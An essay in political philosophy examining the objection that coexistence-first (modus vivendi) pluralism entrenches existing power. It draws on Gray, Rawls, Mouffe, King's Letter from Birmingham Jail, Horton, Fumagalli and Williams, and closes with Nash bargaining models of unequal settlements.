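# The objection that coexistence-first pluralism entrenches existing power and injustice

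## Coexistence-first pluralism and the charge against it

Coexistence-first pluralism is a family of views in political philosophy that make workable peace among people with lasting disagreements the first aim of politics. These views treat agreement about values or justice as secondary or unnecessary. Critics raise what is called the entrenchment objection. They argue that such a peace preserves whatever balance of power the parties brought to it, and that the weaker side continues to bear the burden of maintaining it.

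Birmingham, Alabama, had a peace of this kind for some months. In September 1962 black leaders negotiated with the city's merchants, whose promises included taking down the humiliating racial signs in their stores. In return, the minister Fred Shuttlesworth and the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights agreed to stop all demonstrations. A few signs came down briefly, and the rest stayed up. The quiet still lasted into the next spring, partly because Martin Luther King and his colleagues twice postponed a new campaign to avoid disturbing a mayoral election. King told the story that April in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), addressed to clergymen who had called his protests "unwise and untimely."

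### Three theories of living with disagreement

A modus vivendi is a settlement that the parties accept, often grudgingly and for differing reasons, because they prefer it to continued conflict. The British philosopher John Gray built a political theory on the idea in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He starts from value pluralism, the view that human lives can go well in many ways, some of which conflict and some of which nobody can rank against each other. He thinks claims of justice can conflict too. People who have worked a piece of land for generations and people who lost it to an unjust seizure can both have a just claim to it, and Gray sees no single right way to settle the matter. He concludes that a theory of justice cannot be the common ground of a divided society, because the society is divided over justice too. Such a society needs "common institutions in which many forms of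 life can coexist." Gray wants to judge a regime by how well people can negotiate their conflicts under it, and he thinks non-liberal states can pass this test too.

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed an alternative called overlapping consensus, in which people with different worldviews endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. His model case in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) has three groups of citizens. The first belongs to a religion whose own account of faith leads to toleration. The second holds a liberal philosophy of life like Kant's or Mill's. The third has no wider doctrine behind its politics but finds the political values of a constitutional democracy weighty enough to prevail in normal conditions. All three endorse the same basic liberties, and none treats them as something to bargain with. Rawls wants a public standard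 by which citizens of any faith or social position can examine together whether their institutions are just. He does not base it on a shared religion or philosophy, because he thinks only an oppressive state could keep everyone agreed on one.

Agonistic pluralism, named after the Greek word for a contest, is the view that nobody can end political conflict and that people should carry it on as adversaries who accept each other's right to contest. The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe sets it out in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000). In her account, adversaries fight each other's ideas but not the right to defend them, whereas enemies try to destroy each other. Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but disagree about what those words require, and because no argument will settle the disagreement, she calls this a "conflictual consensus." She wants a real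 clash, such as one between social-democratic and neoliberal readings of citizenship, because she expects people who are offered no such contest to find uglier ones. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, an essay in the magazine Electra, she adds that those who reject the conflictual consensus cannot take part in the contest.

Gray's theory is the clearest case of coexistence-first pluralism, so the objection applies to it most directly. Mouffe is harder to place. Like Gray, she does not believe in a rational consensus, and she sees compromises as respites in an ongoing confrontation. But she distinguishes her "agonistic pluralism" from Gray's use of the same phrase for a rivalry between whole forms of life. She also holds that every consensus is a "stabilization of power" that excludes someone, which is already a good part of the entrenchment objection.

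### Too fragile or too durable

Rawls also criticized the modus vivendi, but for being unstable, which is nearly the reverse of the critics' charge that it entrenches existing power. He compares it to a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Sensible negotiators draft the treaty so that neither state gains by breaking it and both know this. But each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so when conditions change. Rawls gives the example of toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both faiths held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either would have dropped toleration on becoming dominant. His test is therefore whether the parties would keep to the terms if one of them grew much stronger. People in an overlapping consensus would, because they hold the principles for their own sake.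 A modus vivendi fails the test because its stability depends on "happenstance and a balance of relative forces."

Rawls did allow that a modus vivendi can grow into an overlapping consensus. Toleration after the Reformation began as a reluctant alternative to endless civil strife. He conjectures that over generations, people living under liberal terms come to value them, because most religious and moral outlooks are loose enough to adapt, the basic liberties are no longer subject to everyday bargaining, and a record of cooperation builds trust. He remarks that it is difficult to go on believing in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms. But he starts from a modus vivendi whose institutions already meet liberal principles, with basic rights for everybody. He gives no reason to expect the same growth from terms that grant one side less. Such terms would also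 produce little of the trust that drives the process, since that trust comes from fair dealing.

Rawls expects a modus vivendi to collapse when power shifts. Critics who press the entrenchment objection expect power not to shift, in part because of the settlement. These complaints look contradictory, but both depend on the fact that people keep to a modus vivendi as long as nobody able to upset it would gain by doing so. Between near equals, a small change can break that condition, so Rawls is right to call the peace fragile. Where one side is far weaker and stays so, the condition can hold for generations.

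Some of Gray's critics would resist that last step. Alessandro Ferrara, who works in the Rawlsian tradition, argues in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* (2018) that Gray must ultimately explain stability by a balance of power, so that only parties with roughly equal power and stakes have a chance of a stable agreement. He doubts that a common interest in peace could explain why the United States and San Marino should equally abide by shared terms. Segregation in the American South is a hard case for this argument because it bound together very unequal parties and lasted for more than half a century. A defender of modus vivendi can answer that segregation was domination and never an agreement, but this answer depends largely on what counts as accepting a settlement.

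### Where the objection comes from

King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail" contains the version of the objection that most people know. King distinguishes a negative peace, "the absence of tension," from a positive peace, "the presence of justice," and says he has almost concluded that white moderates who prefer the negative kind are a greater obstacle than the Ku Klux Klan. He argues that the marchers brought existing tension in Birmingham into the open rather than creating it. He objects to a settlement that nobody can reopen, but he accepts negotiation. It came before direct action in his four steps of a campaign, and he meant the marches to produce a crisis that would bring the other side back to negotiations.

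The Frankfurt School philosopher Herbert Marcuse made a similar argument against tolerance itself in his essay *Repressive Tolerance* (1965). Where wealth and control of the media are very unequal, he argued, even-handed tolerance of all opinions favors the side that is ahead. His remedy was to withdraw tolerance from right-wing movements. This has a serious drawback, since whoever chooses which movements lose protection holds the sort of power that a modus vivendi is meant to limit. Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), described oppression as something well-meaning people sustain by following ordinary norms, habits and bureaucratic rules, so that a group can suffer exploitation or powerlessness while everyone behaves peaceably. If she is right, peace is poor evidence that the terms of coexistence are tolerable.

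Feminist writers add that the groups who make a settlement are internally divided. Susan Moller Okin and Ayelet Shachar argued that autonomy for a religious or cultural community can strengthen its leaders against members with less power, such as women under religious family law. Postcolonial writers ask who set the terms on which the parties meet. Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, argues that a settler state can recognize Indigenous nations in ways that keep its own authority intact.

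### Four claims in one charge

People usually press all this as a single charge. It contains four claims, and they call for different evidence.

The bargaining claim is that the terms of a settlement follow what each side could do without one, so the stronger side gets more. Birmingham's merchants could break their promise because they had little to lose while the demonstrations were suspended. To change that, King planned the new campaign for the Easter shopping season, when a boycott would hurt them. How much of the claim a defender has to concede depends on the kind of modus vivendi. Federico Zuolo, in *Is modus vivendi the best realistic alternative to public justification liberalism?* (2018), quotes two different definitions. For the political theorist Enzo Rossi, a framework rests on a modus vivendi when its main features could have come out of "a virtually unrestricted bargaining process."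 A defender who accepts this definition concedes nearly all of the claim. John Horton, another theorist of modus vivendi, lets moral principles count among the parties' reasons for acceptance, so a weaker side can sometimes get terms by argument that it could not get by pressure.

The voice claim is that some people who must live under a settlement had no real say in it. King calls a law unjust if a majority inflicts it on a minority who had no part in making it because they could not vote, and he reports Alabama counties with black majorities and not one registered black voter. Sandrine Baume and Yannis Papadopoulos make a related point about consent in *Against compromise in democracy?* (2022), a survey of objections to political compromise that lists unequal resources and silenced dissent as separate worries. Even if nobody agrees to a compromise that violates their own fundamental values,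 this protects only the people whose agreement is sought. The delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 agreed to count slaves in the Southern states as three-fifths of a person for representation and taxation, and no slave was a delegate. Baume and Papadopoulos also relay a serious defense of this Three-Fifths Compromise from the philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz, who argues that giving the slaveholders' representatives everything they wanted would have been worse. He may be right, but the enslaved still had no say in the terms.

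According to the freezing claim, once peace rests on the terms, people treat demands to change them as threats to peace. The clergymen in Birmingham condemned the marches, though peaceful, for precipitating violence, and King likened this to blaming a robbed man for having had money. He had seen the pattern before. In February 1956 Autherine Lucy became the first black student at the University of Alabama. Rioters in the city defended the old terms, and within days the trustees barred Lucy, who had challenged those terms, from classes out of concern for her safety. Calm returned to the campus, and that March King preached a sermon in Montgomery titled *When Peace Becomes Obnoxious* (1956).

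The freezing claim has two limits. First, the danger of violence can be real, and far greater than it was in Alabama. Gray points out that toppling a tyranny may trigger a civil war. King's analogy with the robbed man establishes who is to blame for the violence, but not how much violence a reformer may risk. Second, some freezing is desirable. Rawls wants to fix the basic liberties "once and for all" and take them off the political agenda, because a readiness to reopen them prolongs old hostilities. The freezing claim is therefore a good objection only to terms that were unequal from the start or have become so.

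The standards claim concerns theories, not settlements. It is that a theory that ranks coexistence first has no grounds for calling a stable but oppressive settlement wrong. Ferrara presents this as a dilemma for Gray. If the Assad regime, Islamic State and the al-Nusra front had agreed on terms in Syria, Gray would have to put the result in the same category as the coexistence of worldviews in France or Britain, unless he screened the parties somehow. But if he added moral limits, he would be borrowing from the principled liberalism he wanted to replace, much as a pacifist who permits self-defense has become a just-war theorist.

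The first half of the dilemma somewhat misdescribes Gray's position. Ferrara says that Gray gives peace priority over justice, but Gray writes that neither has "automatic or universal priority" and that some regimes are "thoroughly illegitimate." The second half is a stronger objection. Gray bases his limits on universal human goods and evils but leaves rather open how to weigh them. Hrvoje Cvijanović, in *Modus Vivendi* (2006), applies these limits to Aztec human sacrifice and concludes that the verdict would be arbitrary and would rest on unstated liberal standards. Cvijanović also quotes Gray's later remark that when peace and liberty are at odds, "it is always liberty that loses out."

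Even so, vague limits give a theorist some ground for condemning a stable tyranny, so the standards claim fails in its strongest form, which says there is none. The dispute with Gray is then about how high to set the floor, the minimum standard that no local norm or agreement may override, and what supports it. King appeals to Augustine and Aquinas, but he also offers one candidate that needs no theology, a test under which a law is unjust if a majority compels a minority to obey it and does not bind itself. A weaker form of the standards claim survives in any case. In *Can modus vivendi save liberalism from moralism?* (2019), Rossi argues that liberals who ground political authority in a modus vivendi give up liberalism's privileged standing over other kinds of regime. A reformer could then call a settlement intolerable, but would find it harder to say that a liberal order is better than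 a merely tolerable one.

The four claims reinforce one another. People with little bargaining power get worse terms and often have no way to complain about them. Their silence is mistaken for consent, so the peace looks more settled than it is and the next demand looks more disruptive. If the prevailing theory contains no standard beyond peace, the people making that demand can appeal only to the trouble they can cause. Zuolo gives the treatment of animals as an extreme case. Laws regulate farms and laboratories, most people accept these laws, many vegetarians tolerate them as better than nothing, and there is very little violence. By the usual criteria this is a modus vivendi, even though billions of animals die each year. The animals have no bargaining power and no voice, and Zuolo argues that theorists who rely on modus vivendi alone cannot say how such an arrangement should improve.

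Yet each claim can be true while another is false. Two equally strong communities may strike a bargain in which the male elders on both sides sign away women's rights. The terms between the groups are fair, but the women had no say. A stronger side may win better terms but accept a working procedure for amending them, so that the terms are unequal but not frozen. A theorist may also set demanding minimum standards and condemn a settlement without changing it. In that case the standards claim is false and the other three may all be true, so Gray's insistence on limits answers only one part of the charge.

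The question now also arises for AI. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and co-authors, for example, propose that AI systems follow the norms of each context instead of one set of human values. Such systems would also defer to whoever had the power to set those norms.

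## Do the people who live under a settlement accept it?

Theorists of modus vivendi reply to the voice claim that terms people do not accept were never a modus vivendi, so the theory does not have to defend them. John Horton, the British theorist who has done most to develop the idea since Gray, treats broad acceptance by the people subject to a settlement as essential to it. Whether this answers the objection depends on what counts as acceptance, which Horton defines broadly.

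### How little acceptance requires

In *Deep Disagreement and Political Legitimacy* (2018), an issue of the journal Biblioteca della libertà, Horton applies the idea to constitutions and basic institutions more than to single disputes. People who accept such institutions treat their decisions as authoritative but need not think them right. They may do so for almost any reason, moral or self-interested, but if they go along because of "serious direct threats," Horton considers the arrangement tyranny or oppression. He admits large grey areas around what counts as coercive, and adds that a modus vivendi does not require everyone to sacrifice equally.

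Horton deliberately sets a low bar for acceptance, because people in a divided society seldom meet as equals, and a theory that demanded free and equal consent would disqualify nearly every peace that anyone has made. As a result, people can accept a settlement, in Horton's sense, under duress and at a great disadvantage. A sharecropper who signs a bad contract because the landlord threatened to burn his house down has not accepted it. But if he signs because every landlord in the county offers the same terms and his family has to eat, he has accepted it, since nobody threatened him. Horton says that people are unlikely to accept radically unjust treatment of themselves. That seems too hopeful, since people's ability to refuse depends on what they have to fall back on.

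Other writers make unequal power part of the definition of a modus vivendi. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, quoted in Rossi's *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* (2010), says the division of gains in a modus vivendi depends crucially on the parties' relative power. Rossi thinks this should worry liberals who hope to make the agreement behind their institutions more realistic. They value agreement as an exercise of each person's freedom. If the parties may bargain with whatever they have, the agreement reflects their strength as well as their will, and it loses much of the authority liberals wanted it to have.

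Horton also wants to rely less on what people say. As Roberta Sala explains in her introduction to the Biblioteca della libertà issue, he thinks an observer can infer acceptance from how people behave. This is sensible up to a point, because hardly any government asks its citizens whether they accept the constitution. But people stay quiet for many reasons. A woman who never challenges a religious court may approve of it, lack money for a lawyer, or fear what her relatives would do. Nat Rutherford, another defender of modus vivendi, suggests judging whether an arrangement is acceptable by how much dissent it provokes. By that measure, the most acceptable arrangement might be one whose subjects are too frightened or isolated to dissent.

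Horton could reply that he never meant to tell anyone what to put up with, since he says that he aims to understand politics rather than give instructions and that the theory has only modest normative content. A reformer could then agree that some arrangement is a modus vivendi and still protest against it. This is a fair reply for Horton, but it does little to help coexistence-first pluralism, which recommends workable peace as the first aim of politics. Anyone who recommends this needs acceptance to mean more than that people have not yet rebelled.

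### Who has to be heard

The Italian theorist Corrado Fumagalli examines the acceptance condition most fully, in *Modus Vivendi Arrangements, Stability, and the All-Subjected Principle* (2022). He addresses political realists, including Horton and Rutherford. These realists think political theory should start from conflict and power as they are, and they refuse to derive political standards from moral principles that supposedly hold before politics begins.

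According to Fumagalli, realists want everyone subject to a settlement to accept it because acceptance makes it more stable. People who regard the terms as a foreign imposition may reject them and eventually turn to violence. Groups that distrust one another also need to know that the others support the settlement, and they can know this only if the others show it publicly. Realists cannot argue instead that each person has a right to a say, since that would be a moral principle of the kind they avoid. Fumagalli calls the stability argument a functionalist argument for inclusion because it values inclusion for its contribution to peace.

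People must be able to do certain things before anyone can know that they accept a settlement. Democratic theorists discuss a related idea, the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone subject to the laws should have a say in making them. Fumagalli finds three elements in it: exposure to an institution's power, the democratic assumption that people who live under rules ought to help make them, and people's ability to show how a decision affects them, which also requires that others be ready to listen. Democratic theorists don't need proof of this ability, because they already hold that everyone is entitled to a say. If some people go unheard, they conclude that the procedure is at fault.

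Realists reject the democratic assumption as a moral commitment prior to politics, so they can't rely on it to show that people accept a settlement. Their claim that everyone subject to a modus vivendi accepts it is a factual one, and they need some reason to believe that all these people were able to speak and get a hearing. Fumagalli doubts that they can give one for most societies today, democratic or not. Realists must therefore either keep the requirement and adopt the democratic morality they wanted to avoid, or reject that morality and lose their grounds for saying that people accept the terms.

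He works this out by comparing the people who voice claims during negotiations and the people who later live under the result. In his optimal scenario they are the same people, which happens, if at all, in local disputes that affect a small community. In the standard scenario a few speak for many, and the many come to accept what the few agreed. His examples are representatives who write a ban on cruel punishments into a constitution, which citizens then learn to value, and leaders of ethnic groups who negotiate a peace for the whole population. In the problematic scenario so few people have spoken that one cannot presume enough of the others will go along.

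The problematic scenario has two versions. In the first, the people left out speak up afterwards, for example when a previously invisible group begins to protest. Realists regard this as ordinary politics, but Fumagalli thinks they still have to explain why people who had no effect on the negotiations can now get a hearing. In the second, the people left out never get a hearing. Fumagalli uses the philosopher Charles Mills's phrase "epistemic deafness" for a society's failure to take in what some of its members are telling it, and he notes that people have had to fight merely to count as a political problem.

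When ethnic leaders negotiate a peace, it can be hard to tell the standard scenario from the problematic one. The same leaders negotiate in both, and the difference is whether the people outside the negotiations accept the settlement, which the leaders may not want to find out.

Fumagalli also concludes that settlements which fail the condition may not be stable enough even for realists. This is the weaker half of his argument, because people who cannot get a hearing usually cannot cause much disorder either, and a settlement can last without their acceptance. He partly concedes this when he allows that a charitable reader might require acceptance only from people able to cause unrest. He also cites supporting evidence, a typology by Tim Kelsall, who studies bargains among powerful groups. In Kelsall's partly inclusive settlements, the people who may resort to violence are excluded elites.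 A realist who cares only about stability could therefore drop the weak from the condition and lose little. That theory would be consistent but would concede the voice claim entirely.

Fumagalli considers three ways out for realists. One is to keep the requirement and defend it openly, either as a universal entitlement to take part or as a commitment to democracy. Both defenses rest on some respect for people as agents, the sort of premise realists usually reject. Realists could instead value democracy as a means to stability, but Fumagalli worries that they would then be saying "everything and nothing." In an already stable democracy, almost any inclusive measure contributes a little to peace, but very few contribute much.

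Another way out is to leave the requirement unmentioned and say that enough people, here and now, see the arrangement as a way to avoid violence. But a theory built on deep disagreement would then assume that people agree about whether their society is stable. They may well disagree about that too, and the powerful have an interest in the answer. Fumagalli notes that the perception of stability can feed "a powerful rhetoric to dismiss proposals for amendments," which is very close to the freezing claim.

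The remaining proposal, a balance between the other two, relies on the political theorist Robert Jubb's account of collective action. On this view, a person takes part in a settlement by intending to accommodate the search for stable terms and to go on living with some of the constraints. They need not consent or have made any difference to the outcome. Fumagalli presents this as a direction for research and admits that it offers only a hope of stability. It looks even less promising from the position of people with little power. The sharecropper intends to go on living with the constraints because he has no better plan, and under the revised condition that intention would make him a participant.

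### When power produces the acceptance

Even if everyone subject to a settlement could speak and said they accepted it, they might say so because the people in charge had taught them to. The English philosopher Bernard Williams recognized this problem and included a test for it in the theory that many realists now take as their starting point.

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, says the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation, because nobody can address any other until a state has dealt with it. To be legitimate, a state must also meet what he calls the basic legitimation demand by offering a justification of its power to each person it claims to rule. The demand arises because a ruler who coerces people also claims that it would be wrong for them to fight back, and superior strength cannot justify that claim. Williams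 imagines a group within a state's borders that has virtually no protection from officials or from its neighbors. The state cannot explain to these people why they should not revolt.

Williams's second test, the critical theory principle, discounts acceptance of a justification if that acceptance was produced by the power it is meant to justify. Williams thinks the principle readily discounts a subordinate party's belief in the stories that support hierarchies of race and gender. He considers those stories false or irrelevant by everyone's standards, and he thinks it is easy to explain why the dominant party believes them. If a woman raised under male guardianship says she wants a guardian, that is not enough to justify the institution.

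Williams admits that it is hard to say what it means for power to have "produced" a belief. Every lasting government runs schools, holds ceremonies and rewards loyalty. If "produced" is read broadly, the principle would disqualify even the acceptance that citizens give to the fairest state. If it is read narrowly, the principle would cover only terror and crude indoctrination, and would miss the habits and expectations that worry critics such as Young. According to Rossi's *Being realistic and demanding the impossible*, Williams elsewhere adds that the belief must also serve the interest of the power that causes it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a fair government also benefits from a belief in its fairness. Perhaps the best repair is to ask whether people would still accept the terms if they understood how they had come to accept them. But nobody can answer that by observation,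 especially where people have never had an alternative to compare.

Social psychologists study a related tendency, called system justification, to see the existing social order as fair, which may extend to people disadvantaged by that order. Rossi cites this work to make the modest point that people's moral intuitions bear some relation to the practices they live with. That is reason enough not to take professed acceptance at face value, but it does not settle Williams's question. If poor respondents to a survey call the economy fair, their answer alone does not show whether they believe this because of the power of the rich, because they want reassurance, or because they considered the matter and reached a view the researcher dislikes. A general tendency also cannot show how much of the support for a particular settlement comes from it. Critics should be careful about citing such findings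 to overrule what disadvantaged people say, because they too would then not be listening to them.

A realist may also not be entitled to use the critical theory principle. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that it fits badly with the rest of Williams's theory. Williams wants standards that belong to political life itself, whereas the principle is a standard for how people should form their beliefs.

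### Four answers and what they assume

Defenders of modus vivendi have several answers to the charge that their acceptance condition is too weak. Westphal (2019), in *Theorising modus vivendi*, reports that some critics doubt that realist accounts of legitimacy differ much from the liberal moralism they oppose, while others find them uncritical of domination. An answer to the second criticism is liable to invite the first, because it brings justice back in.

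The most common answer is that domination is not a political settlement. Williams says one group terrorizing another is the situation that politics exists to replace. Rutherford, whom Fumagalli quotes, says that under forced domination "there will be no modus vivendi to speak of." The distinction is substantive, as the case of Alabama shows. The state claimed authority over its black citizens and told them they were wrong to resist, but it had no justification to offer them except race. On Williams's test, its rule over them was to that extent illegitimate, however stable it was.

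But the answer has a gap, which Williams points out. The citizens of ancient Sparta openly treated the Helots, the subject population who worked their land, as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when they took office. Since Sparta claimed no authority over the Helots, it didn't owe them a justification of that authority, and their revolts were simply attempts to fight back. Williams adds that slavery like theirs surely violates rights, but says that explaining why would take a further account. The basic legitimation demand therefore protects only people whom a state claims as its own, and a state can escape it, though not moral criticism, by calling some of the people under its control foreigners or enemies.

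Matt Sleat, himself a realist, raises a different problem in *Legitimacy in Realist Thought* (2014). He argues that no political order is legitimate in the eyes of everyone it rules. People disagree about legitimacy as they do about justice, so every state partly imposes itself on some of its citizens. A realist can concede that even a legitimate state rules these people by something other than politics. Domination is then a matter of degree, and defenders can no longer treat it as different in kind from politics. Or the realist can follow Mark Philp, who counts such coercion as political when it strikes the best available trade-off between coercion and legitimacy for securing order. The need for order then excuses the coercion, which is what the critics objected to.

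The philosopher Charles Larmore thinks the appeal to domination tacitly relies on a theory of justice. In his view, whatever meets Williams's demand must include an idea of the just use of coercion, and that idea must be valid before the state has any authority. Sleat replies that the demand comes from politics itself, because to rule is to claim a right to rule, and that moral values can help meet the demand without being its source. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, also defends Williams against the charge that he tacitly relies on moral claims.

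The reply is convincing about where the demand for justification comes from, but less so about what satisfies it. A medieval bishop and a modern liberal could agree that rulers owe their subjects a justification, and the bishop would offer the divine order of ranks. Williams thinks this justification no longer works because people now see such stories as false, and he concludes that only some form of liberalism will do under modern conditions. His standard is thinner than Rawls's, since it leaves room for disagreement about welfare and much else. Still, his answer to why a modern state may not rank its subjects by birth looks a good deal like a principle of justice.

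Rutherford's second answer treats the instability that Rawls criticized in a modus vivendi as a merit. For Rutherford, being unstable and open to revision allows a theorist to respond to an unjust modus vivendi. Nobody has to regard the terms as final, so people who got a bad deal can try again when circumstances change. King's plan for an Easter boycott in Birmingham depended on such an opportunity.

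The strong can use such openings too. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, armed white supremacists overthrew an elected city government that had the support of black and white voters. They too were reopening terms they disliked. Calling the boycott an improvement and the coup a crime requires comparing the terms each group wanted, and a settlement's instability provides no basis for that comparison. Horton also observes that an effective modus vivendi limits how people may pursue changes to it. Such limits are likely to most restrict people whose only leverage is disruption.

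On Fumagalli's reconstruction, a revision succeeds only if enough parties prefer the new terms to continued disorder, and also prefer them to the old terms because the new ones contain threats to peace better. A change that would be fairer but no more peaceful does not qualify. This test keeps justice out, as realists want, but it counts the complaints of the weak only in proportion to the trouble they can cause.

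Gray relies instead on a universal minimum, a set of limits he draws from human goods and evils. This openly makes justice part of the answer again. Ferrara accuses Gray of borrowing these limits from principled liberalism. In Biblioteca della libertà, Ferrara adds that nobody could hold to them merely because they are expedient, so Gray must think people should accept them because they are right.

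Even so, the limits do not make Gray's theory incoherent. Someone can be sure that slavery is wrong but unsure how a society should divide its income, and a theory can likewise prohibit slavery and leave the division of income to negotiation. The weakness for the voice claim is that such a minimum covers so little. It rules out massacre and slavery but does not obviously rule out the sharecropper's contract or peace talks with no women present, and most of the settlements that critics object to are more like these than like slavery.

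In *The Moral Standing of Modus Vivendi Arrangements* (2016), the philosopher Fabian Wendt argues that modus vivendi arrangements vary in moral standing and that theorists should spell out the factors on which that standing depends. He seeks a position between Rawls, whom he considers too dismissive of modus vivendi, and writers such as Gray, who he thinks treat it as the only legitimate goal of politics.

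This is probably the most useful of the four answers, because it lets a person say that a settlement is worth keeping for now and still treats some people badly. A ceasefire that leaves a minority without schools in its own language can be better than war but worse than another ceasefire the parties could have made. This answer also depends more plainly than the others on values other than peace. If only peace counted, the settlement least likely to break down would always rank highest, and that could be a thoroughly repressive one. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was in some respects more orderly than Iraq in the years after his fall. A theorist who ranks a looser and fairer settlement above that kind of order has to give weight to how the settlement treats people, which makes peace one aim of politics among others. Many defenders of coexistence-first pluralism could accept this, but they would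 have to give up the idea that questions of justice can wait until coexistence is secure.

### Is realism conservative?

All of these answers come from writers who are realists or close to them, and a critic may suspect that realism itself is at fault. Theorists who must start from politics as it is may end up asking for little more. Finlayson (2017), in *With radicals like these, who needs conservatives?*, finds that realism as political philosophers practice it is a conservative presence, but she denies that it has to be. On her account, realists move from a commitment to pay attention to the real world to a particular pessimism about what politics can achieve, and from that pessimism to conservatism, and neither step is necessary.

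In a review of *The Political Is Political*, Koshka Duff (2015) explains that philosophers tend to confuse taking account of how the world is with accepting that it will stay that way. Duff gives the example of a person doing a headstand. They cannot hold the position indefinitely, and it would be unrealistic to plan as though they could. The same may be true of a settlement that lasts only because its victims are exhausted. Whether it is true in a given case is an empirical question, and conservatives and radicals will usually disagree about the evidence.

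Rossi goes further and argues that one kind of realism can be as radical as any political theory. He distinguishes three kinds. The first gives priority to order, which limits it to what could keep order in the actual world, and he agrees that this ties it closely to the status quo. The second judges institutions by the purpose of existing practices, which leaves some room for criticism. The third, radical realism, examines the stories people tell to justify power and rejects those that are not what they purport to be. Horton's theory does not fit neatly into any of these, but its emphasis on peace and security puts it nearest to the first.

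Radical realism makes Williams's critical theory principle the center of the theory. Rossi tries to do this without any moral premise. He draws a comparison with academic refereeing, where letting authors judge their own work would be unwise. Similarly, if states played a central part in creating the modern notion of private property, a theorist should not use that notion to decide whether states are legitimate. Such a justification is flawed because it gives poor grounds for belief, and a critic can point this out without any view about what justice requires. The critic also does not have to show that a better arrangement is feasible, because a bad justification remains bad even if nobody knows what would replace the practice it supports.

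The philosopher David Estlund objects that self-serving arguments can still be sound. Criminal defendants have every reason to argue that they are innocent, but the court still has to answer their arguments. Rossi replies that the issue is whether the evidence is admissible, not how good the argument is. This reply works well against someone who defends a settlement by citing its acceptance among people whose beliefs it has shaped. A judge may exclude such testimony, but that does not show that the settlement is unjust.

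Rossi accepts this limit fairly consistently. He says that people living under capitalism cannot know whether the relation between capitalist and worker is just, because they do not know how they would judge it without present distortions. He also allows that new forms of oppression, with new false stories, might replace those that criticism removes. He places his hope in small experiments in living differently, such as the autonomous Zapatista communities in Chiapas, Mexico. Such experiments could rest on sounder beliefs even if no whole society can copy them.

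Radical realism lets a sharecropper or a woman under a religious court reject the claim that they have accepted their position, without requiring them to design an alternative. They may still find it frustrating, because it does not tell them which terms they could reasonably demand instead. It also has less force against rulers who do not bother to tell a flattering story about their rule, such as the Spartans who ruled the Helots. A realist can still call such rule mere domination, but the reason for ending it would have to come from outside radical realism.

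## How unequal terms arise in bargaining models

Game theorists have formalized Gaus's remark that the parties' relative power decides how a modus vivendi divides the gains. The people in their simplest models just want more of something rather than less, and have no hatred or prejudice. Any inequality in the results must therefore come from the parties' positions or from how they learn.

### Dividing ten units

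In 1950 the mathematician John Nash studied two people who can share a resource if they agree on how to divide it. If they fail to agree, each receives a fallback payoff, and this pair of payoffs is called the disagreement point. Nash set out several conditions for a reasonable solution, including that the two waste nothing and that people in identical positions get identical shares. He proved that only one division meets them all. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) explain in *Power by Association* that this division maximizes the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their fallback payoffs.

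Suppose a landlord and a sharecropper have to divide a harvest of ten units, and each values every unit equally. Their gains from agreeing add up to a fixed amount, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each gets their fallback payoff plus half of what remains. If neither would get anything without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each takes 5. If the landlord could earn 4 by renting to someone else while the sharecropper would have nothing, the disagreement point is (4, 0). They split the remaining 6 equally, so the landlord gets 7 and the sharecropper 3. If the landlord could also burn down the sharecropper's house, a loss of 4 for the sharecropper, the disagreement point becomes (4, −4). Each then gains 5 over their fallback, so the landlord gets 9 and the sharecropper 1.

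Both sides accept all three settlements because each side does better with any of them than with none. The sharecropper gains 5 from the last settlement, which takes him from −4 to 1, but only 3 from the one before, which takes him from 0 to 3. The threat makes a settlement more valuable to him even though it worsens the terms. How much people would lose if a settlement collapsed is therefore poor evidence that it treats them well.

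Horton's rule against direct threats would exclude the 9 to 1 division but not the 7 to 3 division. In a 1953 paper, Nash interpreted disagreement points as threats that the parties make before they bargain. Economists who later applied his solution to marriage predicted, without relying on threats, that wives would do more of the housework because women could expect to be poorer than men after a divorce.

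In a bargaining experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), subjects responded to their bargaining positions less than Nash's solution predicts. They did so even though they had earned their fallback payoffs and, about a quarter of the time, one subject's fallback was worth more than half of the total, which made an equal split worse for that person than no deal. A better fallback therefore tends to bring a larger share, but people's attachment to equal shares can weaken this tendency.

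### How a convention forms without malice

The two people in Nash's model settle everything in a single deal, but many terms of coexistence develop over many small encounters in which people repeat what has worked. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor surveys models of this process in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022). Most use the Nash demand game, in which two people each demand part of a resource. If the demands add up to no more than the resource, both people get what they asked for. If not, both get their fallback payoffs. The table gives the payoffs for a resource of ten units, possible demands of 4, 5 and 6, and fallbacks of zero, with the row player's payoff first.

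| | Demand 4 | Demand 5 | Demand 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | **4, 6** |
| **Demand 5** | 5, 4 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 6** | **6, 4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The pairs in bold are stable, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own demand. If one player demands 4 and the other demands 6, the first would get nothing by asking for 5 instead. The second would get nothing by asking for more than 6, and asking for less would only reduce their share.

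In a population without visible groups, learning usually leads everyone to demand 5. The alternative is a mixture in which two-thirds of people demand 4 and one-third demand 6. Both types average 4 units per encounter, because people who demand 6 get nothing when they meet each other, and people who demand 4 leave part of the resource unclaimed when they meet each other. Everyone would be better off with equal shares, which is the main reason fair division emerges so often in these models.

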